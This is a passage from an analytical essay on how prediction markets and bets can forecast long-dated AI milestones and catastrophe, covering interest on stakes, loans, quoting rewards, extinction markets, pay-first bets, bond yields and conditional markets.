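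The event's true chance was 5% in half the markets and 95% in the other half. The copies did not know this, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with the true chance. They then traded for ten rounds through an order book. Afterwards they divided their remaining cash between a safe asset that returned 4% a year and a riskier one with an expected return of 10%. The event resolved after four days in half the markets and after two years in the rest, and in half of each group the contracts paid interest at the safe rate. Each combination had 100 markets:

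| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final price error, in points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Gap between price and average belief, in points | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 75% | 17% | 74% | 62% |
| Final gap between best bid and offer | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 1.1¢ | 2.3¢ |
| Money traded | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |

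Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 points to the price error. Interest removed 0.60 of those points, or about 83%, but this estimate is imprecise because the margin of error on the 0.60 runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. When Maresca averaged the errors over all ten rounds instead of using only the last round, the effect of interest was too small to distinguish from zero.

Interest had a much clearer effect on how much the copies put in, which rose from 17% to 62% of their wealth. Maresca argues that this increase may matter more than accuracy, because thin markets are easier to manipulate.

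The simulation is a fair test of whether interest gets traders to commit money, but it is weaker evidence that long waits barely distort prices. After 200 draws, a typical copy's own estimate was already within a couple of points of the truth, so trading could add little accuracy. Nobody has comparable data on the arrival of human-level AI. Informed people disagree about it by tens of points, and they have to spend time to learn more.

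No one in the simulation traded for fun or publicity. A copy that believed 5% and could earn 8% safely over two years would gain by buying No only when Yes cost more than about 12 cents. A Yes price of 11 cents could therefore have lasted, but no copy had a reason to push it that high. The real market on Christ's return did have buyers who traded for fun or publicity.

Maresca's design also omits mid-range prices, where most AI questions lie, and waits longer than two years. Finally, the copies took part because a program called on each of them every round, whereas the foundation has to find forecasters who are willing to take part.

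### Loans against positions

An exchange can also let Ben borrow against his shares and use the money elsewhere. Manifold, which uses play money, did this for years, lending users part of the value of their positions and taking the loan back when they sold. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* claims that Manifold has no way to offset the wait, but a commenter there corrected this by pointing to the loans.

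A loan at the market rate helps people who could earn more than that rate elsewhere. It does not help someone whose alternative is a bond, because he pays as much interest on the loan as he would have earned on the bond. Suppose Ben could earn 10% a year elsewhere, so without a loan he would buy No only while Yes cost more than 71 cents. If the exchange lent him 80% of his stake at 5%, he would keep buying until Yes cost about 57 cents.

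An interest-free loan works like interest paid on the amount lent. The foundation could lend Ben the whole $13,219 he needed to move its price to 20 cents, but forgoing 4% a year on that sum for ten years would cost about $4,400 in today's money.

Lending has a further cost because some borrowers won't repay. Suppose Ben buys No at 54 cents with 43 cents of borrowed money. A company then demonstrates a system that almost meets the criteria, and No falls to 30 cents. Ben owes 13 cents a share more than his shares are worth, and he could default. Some Manifold users have gone into debt by betting, abandoned their accounts and opened new ones. An exchange can normally sell a borrower's position before it is worth less than the loan, but not if the price falls in one step, as it may on AI news.

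*Manifold spin off MNX, a real money decentralized market for AI-related assets* (2026) announced a real-money exchange where traders can borrow to bet on prediction markets and on prices such as the rent of AI chips. Borrowing makes forecasters' correct bets more profitable, but it also lets gamblers place bigger bets.

### Converting No shares

On questions with several possible answers, an exchange can return some of the collateral early. Suppose a market asks which of three companies, A, B or C, will have the best AI model at the end of next year, and Ada holds one No share on A and one on B. At most one of those companies can win, so at least one of her shares will pay $1, and both will if C wins. Her two shares pay the same as $1 plus a Yes share on C. Polymarket lets her swap them for that at any time, so she can get the dollar back without waiting for the market to resolve.

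More generally, a set of *m* different No shares converts into *m* − 1 dollars and one Yes share on each remaining answer. Gebele and Matthes show that when traders are nearly sure all *m* answers are wrong, the average No share should sell for 1 − (1 − D)/*m* instead of D, because traders have to wait for only one of the *m* dollars.

The foundation's market over dates, for example, has ten one-year periods and an eleventh answer for "later or never". Suppose everyone is certain that the milestone won't arrive within ten years, and all the answers pay out at the end of the tenth year. In an ordinary Yes/No market with D at 0.67, No sells for 67 cents and Yes for 33. With conversion, one No share on each of the ten years becomes $9 and one share in "later or never", which sells for 67 cents. Each No share is therefore worth 96.7 cents, and a Yes share on any single year costs 3.3 cents.

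But the ten Yes prices still add up to 33 cents. Conversion lets traders correct one year's price relative to another's, but it doesn't help answer the foundation's original question of whether the milestone will arrive within ten years. It also works only when exactly one answer will be right, so it can't be used on an ordinary ladder of deadlines.

Prices on Polymarket mostly fit the formula. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain No shares stayed closer to $1 in events with conversion, and closer with six to eight answers than with three to five. However, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of long shots did not lose less in events with shared collateral. Both results can be true, because Gebele and Matthes looked only at the highest prices, where the discount for waiting is easiest to see, and other factors may keep ordinary long shots too expensive. Fees on trades and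 conversions also weaken the effect.

Gebele and Matthes add that interest is largely wasted on markets with conversion, because little money is locked up there until resolution. The markets on which Polymarket pays 4% include the 2028 presidential nominations, which have many candidates.

### Stakes held in an index fund

If Ben's stake were already in the stock market, he would have no reason to compare the contract with it. Forecasters have often suggested that traders bet units of an index fund instead of dollars. A Yes share would cost a fraction of a unit and pay one unit if the event happened. The stock market's long-run return would go to whoever won the bet, so even a trader who wanted 10% a year could correct a small pricing error.

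The trouble is that the fund's value may depend on the event. Let S be the value of one unit at resolution. A trader who pays *p* units for a Yes share gives up something worth *p* × S on that day, and receives S if the event happens. She breaks even when

*p* = E[S × event] / E[S]

Here E is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability, and "event" is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the milestone has a 30% chance, and one unit will be worth $2 if AI reaches it and $1 otherwise. The average value of a unit is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = $1.30, and 60 cents of that comes from outcomes where AI reaches the milestone. The price is 0.60/1.30, or about 46%.

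In general, the price's odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the fund's value with the event to its value without:

| Fund's value if the event happens, compared with if it doesn't | Price when the chance is 10% | Price when the chance is 30% | Price when the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2% | 8% | 17% |
| The same | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 14% | 39% | 60% |
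| Twice | 18% | 46% | 67% |
| Five times | 36% | 68% | 83% |

So the price would make an AI boom look too likely, and an AI disaster that wrecked the stock market look far too unlikely. Dividing the odds by the right ratio would correct this, but nobody knows that ratio. A price of 46% means a 36% chance if AI would raise the fund's value by half, and 15% if AI would multiply the fund's value by five.

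The formula also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not the fund doubles. For someone with logarithmic utility who keeps all her savings in the fund, a dollar is worth half as much if the fund doubles. This exactly cancels the doubling, so she would pay 30% for a contract staked in the fund. She would pay too little for an ordinary cash contract, about 18%, even with interest to compensate for the wait. The foundation could not tell from the price which kind of trader had set it. On questions that will change how rich everybody is, cash stakes and fund stakes can both distort prices, in opposite directions.

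In an index-fund market, the sponsor has to hold its subsidy in the fund too. With an LMSR, the foundation could lose at most its initial $10,000 worth of units, but those units might be worth $20,000 by the time it had to hand them over. If each trader could choose an asset, the exchange would need a separate market for every choice, and each would be thinner.

### Paying people to post quotes

Compensating traders for the wait doesn't help if they find no offers to accept. An exchange can pay makers to keep offers open, and Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* gives its formula. Each rewarded market has a daily sum of money and a maximum distance from the mid-price. With a 3-cent maximum, an offer *s* cents from the mid-price scores ((3 − *s*)/3)² points per share, so an offer 1 cent away scores 0.44 and one 2 cents away scores 0.11.

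Suppose a market pays $30 a day in rewards for posting quotes. Ada posts 100 shares on each side, 1 cent from the mid-price, and scores 44 points. Ben posts 200 on each side, 2 cents away, and scores 22. If nobody else posts, Ada earns $20 and Ben $10, although Ben offered twice as many shares. Polymarket checks the order book at a random moment every minute, so both have to keep their quotes posted all day to collect the full amount.

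A maker's score depends on the side with fewer points. A maker who posts on only one side still scores a third of the points while the mid-price is between 10 and 90 cents, but scores nothing outside that range. On an AI catastrophe contract at 3 cents, a maker would therefore have to post offers both above and below that price to score any points.

One advantage of these rewards for slow questions is that makers receive them daily instead of at resolution. A maker who ends up with equal numbers of Yes and No shares can exchange the pairs for cash immediately, without waiting for the outcome.

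But makers can also withdraw their offers. At $30 a day, all the makers in a market together lose about 2 cents for each minute they are away. If a laboratory announces a breakthrough, they will remove their offers, check the news, and come back at the new price. An LMSR has to keep trading through the announcement, which costs the sponsor more but pays whoever corrects the price.

Since early 2026 outsiders have been able to fund these rewards. Van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* reports that anyone can now attach them to any market, whereas the exchange used to choose the markets. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000 with a limit of $100 a day, which lasts ten days. The sponsor gets no share of the proceeds and can't withdraw the money. The foundation's $10,000 would last eleven months at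 $30 a day. Spread over ten years, it would come to $2.74 a day, which could reward at most two makers because Polymarket does not pay out amounts below $1. Kalshi had its own programme until October 2026, which DeFi Rate describes as paying $10 to $1,000 a day for standing offers on qualifying markets.

Before Polymarket opened up sponsorship, one of its active traders tried to raise $55,000 to pay rewards of $30 a day on each of ten AI markets for six months. Polymarket then had about 25 AI markets, and it paid only $5 a day on the market for whether an AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader argued that $30 would significantly increase liquidity, with diminishing returns beyond that. He expected market makers to accept modest pay because the chance of something a year away rarely changes much from day to day, so they would seldom lose to traders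 with newer information.

That is a reasonable argument for quiet periods, though one surprise release could cost a maker months of rewards. The trader also disclosed that he stood to gain from the money. The plan does not appear to have gone ahead. A member of Polymarket's team was interested, but Polymarket had no formal way to accept such funding then. It has one now, so a sponsor with $55,000 could do the same thing without asking anybody.

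Open sponsorship adds a problem for anyone reading the price. TradeInformer points out that the most obvious reason to sponsor a market is to have a large position in it. Van Haaster reports a related worry, that a sponsor with better information could pay for standing offers and then trade against the people who posted them. Such trading would still improve the price, but makers would learn to avoid sponsored AI markets.

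### Does more liquidity make a price more accurate?

The trader behind the $55,000 plan justified it by saying that the most profitable people on Polymarket don't spend time on markets where they can bet only a few dollars. The trader said that if they see an odd price in a market with plenty of offers, it's worth their time to research the question and bet on the answer.

The best view of what reward money buys comes from the Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ will return before 2027. On 17 February 2026 a sponsor added about $70,000 in rewards, seven times the foundation's whole budget. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* compared the order book in the week before with the three days after:

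| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares on offer near the current price | 1× | 15× |
| Cost of pushing the price up by 1 cent | 1× | 7.8× |
| Moments when someone could buy $100,000 of Yes | 4.3% | 100% |
| Active makers in a day | 302 | 639 |

The offers arrived within minutes. They were also replaced faster: they were fully replenished within 30 seconds after half of large trades, up from just over a quarter before. Anyone who wanted to move the price to create a misleading headline would have needed much more money.

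The rewards also attracted weaker traders. Among wallets that had traded before the sponsorship, 65.6% were in profit, with a median gain of $30.10, compared with 56.6% and $7.52 among those that arrived the day after. This comparison exaggerates the difference in skill because the newcomers had less time to make money.

Telonex, which sells market data, did not measure accuracy, but the price may have been too high. Yes shares cost around 3 to 4 cents, although almost all the traders thought the event was impossible. The rewards paid people to post offers close to the current mid-price, not to lower it, which makes the price equally hard to move whether or not it is accurate.

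Paul Tetlock's 2008 study of TradeSports, a betting exchange for sport and finance, is the best-known evidence against the trader's explanation. He found that prices in more liquid contracts were no closer to the outcomes than prices in less liquid ones, and were sometimes further away. One explanation he offered is that people who leave standing offers underestimate how much the people accepting them know. Their offers absorb informed trades that would otherwise have moved the price, so it reacts more slowly to news. But his contracts all settled soon and probably already had enough traders, whereas a ten-year AI contract may have nobody to correct its price.

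Thin markets sometimes forecast badly, as Kalshi's House-district contracts did in 2024. Kalshi's prices were more accurate than the poll-based models in bigger races, but those races had more polls and more reporting as well as more money, so the comparison can't show which of these made the prices accurate.

Experiments avoid that difficulty. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, the LMSR beat the order book by the widest margin on questions with little activity, which suggests that automated standing offers help when people post few of their own. In Maresca's simulation, interest more than tripled the money committed to two-year contracts but improved the final price by only 0.6 points. The gap between bids and offers stayed almost twice as wide as in the four-day markets, though the prices were about as accurate. Extra liquidity seems to add little once traders are well informed.

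A sponsor could test whether quoting rewards make prices more accurate by randomly choosing which of many short-dated AI contracts to reward, then comparing the two groups' Brier scores. Ten contracts would be far too few, because luck in the outcomes would hide any difference between the groups. Rewarding 200 contracts at $30 a day for a month each would cost $180,000.

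## Questions where the winners could not be paid

Interest, loans and quoting rewards help a trader who has to wait for her money, but not one who won't be alive to collect it. Anyone who buys Yes in Manifold's market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" would be dead if the market resolved in her favour. In June 2026 the price was 14%. The market had 814 traders, more than Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI, and they had traded about 4.2 million mana, the site's play money.

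### Why the 14% is closer to a poll

*AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov's post on the forum LessWrong, lists many markets of this kind. One is about whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the other markets correctly. A commenter warned that these markets "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls", because Yes holders can't benefit from being right.

Some people buy Yes to register an opinion, and others hope to resell at a higher price. Each reseller needs a later buyer, and whoever holds the share at the end gets nothing.

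Traders who bet No can collect, but only in 2100. At 4% a year, a dollar paid then is worth about 5 cents today. If the market used real money and paid no interest, traders who wanted a 4% annual return would pay no more than 5 cents for a No share. They would therefore have no reason to correct an inflated Yes price unless it rose above 95 cents.

Play money would not reward a correct Yes on human extinction, because nobody would be left to recognise it. The usual defence of play money is that people who can't spend their winnings care more about being right than about profit, which may be true on other questions.

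On Metaculus, where forecasters stake nothing, the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) stood at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. That is a seventh of Manifold's probability of extinction, though it should be at least as high, because extinction would also bring the population below 5,000. Nobody has a financial reason to make either number accurate. Metaculus scores forecasters on accuracy, but this doesn't solve the incentive problem, because if humanity survives, the best score goes to whoever said 0%.

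One Manifold market pays on the price of another, which asks about human extinction. The extinction market belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone, and it stood at 21% in September 2023. In June 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 12% chance that its price would be above 21% in the third quarter of that year. Winners could be paid before any extinction, because they were betting on a later forecast instead of the outcome.

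### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome than in the other

Extinction is the extreme case of a more general problem. Let w1 be what an extra dollar is worth to a trader if the event happens, and w0 what it is worth if it doesn't. She believes the chance is q and buys a Yes share at price p. She gains 1 − p dollars if the event happens and loses p dollars if it doesn't, so the trade is worth

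q(1 − p)w1 − (1 − q)p w0

to her on average. This is zero when

p = w1 q / (w1 q + w0(1 − q))

She gains by buying Yes below that price and No above it, so she pushes the price there instead of to q.

A scoring rule has the same problem. A forecaster paid by the quadratic score loses (1 − r)² dollars if she reports r and the event happens, and r² if it doesn't. If she weights those losses by what a dollar is worth to her in each case, she minimises her expected loss by reporting the price in the formula. That price equals her true probability only if w1 and w0 are equal.

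In terms of odds, the price is the trader's true odds multiplied by w1/w0, as with stakes held in an index fund:

| Value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with if it doesn't | Price from someone who believes 10% | Price from someone who believes 50% | Price from someone who believes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| The same | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Half | 5% | 33% | 82% |
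| One tenth | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| Nothing (extinction) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row fits traders with logarithmic utility in a world where AI makes everybody ten times as rich. A trader who is 90% sure that this world is coming will pay less than 50 cents for a Yes share.

If everyone had the same ratio and the foundation knew it, the foundation could calculate the belief from the price. But people's ratios differ. Suppose Ada and Ben both put the chance of human-level AI at 50%. Ada would lose her job if it arrived, so a dollar would then be worth twice as much to her, and she would pay up to 67 cents for Yes. Ben owns shares in AI companies, so a dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to him, and he would sell Yes for anything above 9 cents. They could trade at any price in between, even though they agree on the probability.

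The outcome of a private bet can also change how much its payout is worth. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Caplan pays Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if AI changes the world economy drastically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. If AI quadrupled everyone's income, the $5,000 would be worth about as much to Karnofsky as $1,250 would without the boom. In an economic collapse it might be worth far more, provided Caplan could still pay.

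The price in the extinction row can't be converted back into a probability, because people who think extinction is 10% likely and people who think it is 90% likely both push the price towards zero.

### Why a larger subsidy only pays No buyers

Suppose the foundation opens a market on whether AI will kill everyone within ten years. It uses the same LMSR, starting at 50 cents with a maximum loss of $10,000, and pays enough interest to compensate traders for waiting. Ben thinks the chance is 1% and Ada thinks it is 50%. Both gain by buying No at any price below $1, because No loses only if everyone is dead, and then they could not have used the money anyway.

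A trader who moves the Yes price from 50 cents to 1 cent makes $9,855 if humanity survives. If the foundation raises its budget to $100,000, the profit rises to $98,550, but the price still ends up at 1 cent. The extra money goes to people who buy No, whatever they believe.

Ada might not trade anyway, because if she expects to die soon she may prefer to spend her money now. That doesn't help the foundation, since Ben pushes the price to the same level without her.

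If the market paid no interest on her stake, Ada would compare a No share with a bond, and both would be worthless to her if everyone died. The chance of extinction would therefore not affect her choice, and she would trade exactly like someone who thought extinction was impossible. The Yes price would stop at 33 cents, and a newspaper could report a one-in-three chance of human extinction although the price reflected only a 4% bond rate.

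### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can still bet on the end of the world if the sceptic pays the pessimist now and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in January 2017. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world has not ended if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. The bet hardly needs a judge, because Yudkowsky only has to pay if plenty of people are around to check.

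The repayments that suit both sides depend on their beliefs and on D. Suppose the sceptic puts the chance of extinction at s, the pessimist puts it at u, and the repayment is k dollars for every dollar paid now. The sceptic values the repayment at kD(1 − s) today, so he gains if k is more than 1/(D(1 − s)). The pessimist values it at kD(1 − u), so she gains if k is less than 1/(D(1 − u)). Some k satisfies both conditions whenever u is greater than s.

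Suppose the bet is for $1,000 over ten years, and safe investments earn 2% a year above inflation, so D is 0.82. Ben, who thinks the chance is 1%, wants at least $1,234 back. The most that a pessimist should promise is:

| Pessimist's chance of extinction within ten years | Largest repayment, adjusted for inflation | Equivalent interest rate above inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,357 | 3.1% |
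| 25% | $1,629 | 4.9% |
| 50% | $2,443 | 8.9% |
| 90% | $12,214 | 25.0% |

If Ada thinks the chance is 50%, she and Ben could agree on a repayment of $1,800. She gets $1,000 to spend while she expects money to matter, and he earns 5.9% a year above inflation if the world survives and she pays.

The bet is a loan, so the pessimist should compare it with what a bank would charge. If Ada can borrow at 5% above inflation, $1,000 costs her $1,649 after ten years, and she will promise Ben no more than that. Anyone who puts the chance above about 26% would have the same limit, so Ben can't tell from her promise whether she believes 30% or 90%. Caplan described the Yudkowsky bet as mainly a bet that interest rates, after inflation, would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years.

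Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn promised to pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. This time Caplan's money doubles in under four years. Assuming investments earn 2% a year above inflation, the bet is good value for Colbourn only if he puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above roughly 46%, compared with 35% for Yudkowsky's bet.

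Those percentages are not reliable evidence of either man's forecast, because the sums are small and a public bet draws attention to the bettor's cause. Yudkowsky also had another motive. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they would if they believed what they say. This is a fair challenge to somebody who is 99% sure of catastrophe, but somebody who puts the chance at 50% has an even chance of having to repay. Lenders also limit how much anyone can borrow without income or collateral. Many pessimists care more about preventing the catastrophe than about enjoying the time left, and few of them could prevent it with a personal loan.

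The sceptic also risks not being repaid. If Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that Ada will default, he needs $1,542 instead of $1,234, which rules out a bet with anybody who puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Ada has to repay him only in the future she thought less likely, and she may have spent the money by then. The 2017 bet includes a clause on what the parties' heirs would owe and to whom.

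Collateral is the usual protection against default, but cash collateral defeats the purpose here. If Ada has to lock up $1,800 to receive $1,000, she has $800 less to spend than if she had never made the bet. Pledging a house works better, because she can live in it while it secures the debt. An exchange like Polymarket, which holds a full dollar for every pair of shares, can't offer a pay-first contract without becoming a lender.

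Ben's money is locked up too. He can't easily sell Ada's promise if he needs cash in year three, so he will want a higher repayment than he would for a bond he could sell on any working day.

The foundation could take Ben's side itself, and would get most of its money back if the world survived. But if it offered $1,000 to whoever promised the largest repayment, people who didn't intend to repay could promise any amount. It would have to check each bidder's credit, and would then learn little beyond the rates at which bidders can borrow.

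### Lesser disasters and warning signs

A sponsor can instead ask about events that leave the winners alive. Kendiukhov's list includes markets on whether a military operation to slow AI down will take place by 2030 or 2035. Another Manifold market, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, splits the probability among dates. In February 2026 traders put 22% on "Never", which leaves a 78% chance of such a disaster before 2100. The market had only eight traders, so that figure is weak evidence.

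Even in a busy market on a lesser disaster, the price excludes the chance that everyone dies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 20% chance that it kills at least a million people but leaves survivors, and a 70% chance of neither. The true chance of at least a million deaths is 30%, but Yes holders can use their winnings only in the 20% case, so the price settles at 20/(20 + 70), or about 22%. If the disaster also made survivors poor, a dollar would be worth more to them and the price would be higher.

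A more serious objection is that lesser disasters need not go together with extinction. A disaster might shock governments into controlling AI, or it might show that they can't. Suppose Ada and Ben both put the chance of a lesser disaster at 30%, but disagree about what follows:

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if the disaster happens | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of extinction if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% |
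| Overall chance when the disaster has a 30% chance | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Overall chance when the disaster has a 60% chance | 5.2% | 12.2% |

If the price of the disaster contract rises from 30 to 60 cents, Ada should become less worried about extinction and Ben should become nearly twice as worried. A contract on the disaster alone cannot forecast the link between the disaster and extinction, so the foundation needs a separate forecast of that link. Extinction could also come without a smaller disaster first, and the contract's price would then stay low until it was too late to act.

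A market can also depend explicitly on survival. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* will pay according to a 2100 poll on how high people should have put the risk from AI in 2023. Its 17 traders had settled on 38%.

### The forecast that interest rates may already contain

Bond investors lend money for thirty years or more, so they must judge, at least implicitly, whether they will be alive to be repaid and how much they will need the money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this makes interest rates a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect to die soon, or to be far richer soon, have little reason to save. Lenders therefore become scarce, and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, rise.

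The formula behind the argument is

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for their yearly chance of dying, g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ measures how strongly people want to spread their spending evenly over time. In the forum post that first made the argument, Chow and colleagues set σ to 1 and ρ to 1%. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, a common definition of an AI-driven boom, gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add 5 percentage points to ρ.

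The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year bond that paid 2.4% less than inflation each year. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who realised it could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates.

They also found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The evidence on death comes from studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the mechanism, but none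 involves 30% growth or a threat to everybody at once.

The argument also relies on informed investors to correct a wrong interest rate, and they may have little reason to. Suppose an investor is sure that AI will either kill her or make her extremely rich in ten years. She can bet that bond prices will fall, but she benefits only if other people come to share her view while money still matters to her. She can also stop saving, but even a billionaire's spending is too small compared with the world's savings to move the rate much. A few well-informed traders can correct an ordinary mispricing, but correcting this one might require tens of millions of people to save less.

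This reply is weaker for investors who expect gradual change, because they would have years to enjoy their profits. It is also weaker for those who think money will still matter after transformative AI arrives. Many of them have bet on AI companies' shares instead, but Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide because an AI boom would raise both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them.

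Others question whether a richer future would make people save less. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that growth brings better things to buy as well as more of them. If a dollar in 2040 could buy a cure for ageing, people might save more for 2040, which would lower interest rates. This is the case where w1 is larger than w0 in the formula for payoffs of unequal worth.

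People might also save more if wealth determined who controlled the AI systems that replaced workers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this competition for control. One-year interest rates still rose to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. So, at least in that model, this kind of saving would not keep rates low if transformative AI were close.

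Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied bond yields around 15 AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted at least 15 trading days. Under their model, each release led investors to expect slower growth, or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.13 points, or some of both.

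The result suggests that bond investors react to AI news, but in the opposite direction from what believers in fast progress would expect. However, the sample is small, and three of the releases came within five weeks of each other at the end of 2023, so an unrelated fall in yields during that period would have been counted three times.

Their model also gives a rough way to turn a yield into a probability. If there is a chance u that money becomes worthless before a bond maturing in T years pays out, the bond's yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − u)/T. For a bond maturing in ten years, a 10% chance adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly yield, and a 50% chance adds about 7, the same extra interest Ada would pay in her bet with Ben.

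The 10-year US yield was 5.10% on 15 October 2026 (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the real yield is about 2.6%. The implied chance that money becomes worthless within ten years depends on what the real yield would have been without AI. The chance is 23% if that yield would have been zero, about 10% if it would have been 1.5%, and zero if it would have been 2.6%. Nobody knows which is right, and the formula doesn't help, because with Chow and colleagues' own settings it gives a real yield of 3% without any AI boom, which is above the actual yield.

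The rise since 2022 also has more ordinary explanations. Wolfers (2026), in *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market*, links higher yields to borrowing by the US government and borrowing to build AI infrastructure. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also attributes them to technology companies' debt. Heavy borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates whether or not anyone expects 30% growth or extinction.

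The foundation could get this forecast for free, but even a perfect reading would not show whether to expect extinction or unlimited abundance, which is what the foundation most wants to know. Andrews and Farboodi show that both outcomes have the same effect on the price of every asset in their model, because money is useless to people in either case.

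## Conditional questions and short-dated indicators

If the price of a contract on a lesser AI disaster doubled, one person might worry less about extinction and another might worry more, because they disagree about what the disaster would lead to. A conditional market can forecast the link between the disaster and extinction. Its trades count only if a stated condition, such as the disaster, comes true. Otherwise everyone gets their money back.

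The foundation might want to know, for example, how likely an AI catastrophe would be if governments signed a treaty limiting AI development. The contract could define a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, so that winning traders could still be alive to collect.

### Two ways to bet on one event given another

The usual design is a refunded bet. Ada pays 12 cents for a Yes share in "catastrophe if treaty". If governments sign no treaty by the deadline, the exchange returns her 12 cents. If they do sign one, the share pays $1 if the catastrophe happens and nothing if it doesn't. Her expected profit in dollars is

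P(treaty) × (P(catastrophe given treaty) − 0.12)

The chance of a treaty affects how much the trader expects to make, but not which side she should take. She expects to gain by buying whenever she thinks the conditional probability is above 12%, so the price can serve as a forecast of that probability if we ignore the wait for the market to resolve. Metaculus uses the same idea for forecasters who stake nothing. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that they give one forecast for each answer to a "parent" question, and the site scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

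An exchange can also avoid refunds by selling ordinary contracts on combinations of events. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* proposes four kinds of share for a choice between two actions, one for each pairing of an action with a good or bad outcome. The conditional probability then follows from an identity:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose a "treaty and catastrophe" share costs 1 cent and a "treaty and no catastrophe" share costs 24 cents. The price of a catastrophe given a treaty is then 1/25, or 4%. Ada can recreate a bet that is refunded if there is no treaty by buying one "treaty and catastrophe" share for 1 cent and 0.04 of a 75-cent "no treaty" share for 3 cents. Without a treaty she gets her 4 cents back, and with one she holds a share that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe. She can also sell the "no treaty" piece as soon as talks collapse, instead of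 waiting for a refund.

However, dividing one small price by another magnifies errors. If the treaty trades between 4 and 6 cents and the combination between 0.5 and 1.5 cents, the conditional probability could be anywhere from 8% to 38%. Trading also spreads over more contracts. *ParlayMarket* (2026) proposes an automated market maker that treats trades in single events and in combinations as evidence about one shared set of probabilities. SciCast did much the same with points.

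### What an unlikely condition costs

In a refunded bet, a trader gives up interest on her stake whatever happens, but can profit only if the condition comes true. Let *c* be the chance of the condition and *q* her probability for the event if it holds. If the refund and the payout both come at the end, she gains by buying Yes only below

*q* × *c* / (*c* + 1/D − 1)

where D is the discount factor. At 4% interest, the no-trade band for someone who believes 50% is:

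| Chance of the condition | Band if the market lasts one year | Band if it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 48¢ to 52¢ | 34¢ to 66¢ |
| 50% | 46¢ to 54¢ | 25¢ to 75¢ |
| 20% | 42¢ to 58¢ | 14¢ to 86¢ |
| 5% | 28¢ to 72¢ | 5¢ to 95¢ |
| 1% | 10¢ to 90¢ | 1¢ to 99¢ |

The 20% row is realistic for a treaty. Traders on Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium* put the chance of an enforced halt to frontier AI development before 2034 at 23%, though there were only nine of them. An exchange can narrow these bands by paying interest, and by letting people stake the same dollar on both "if treaty" and "if no treaty", since it must refund one of the two bets.

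Even with interest, the expected subsidy shrinks in proportion to the chance that the condition holds. In the foundation's $10,000 LMSR market, Ben expected to make $2,781 by moving the price from 50 cents to 20. If the market counts only in the 5% of cases where the condition holds, he expects $139. The foundation gets its money back in the other 95%, but traders know this beforehand and do only as much research as a $500 subsidy would pay for.

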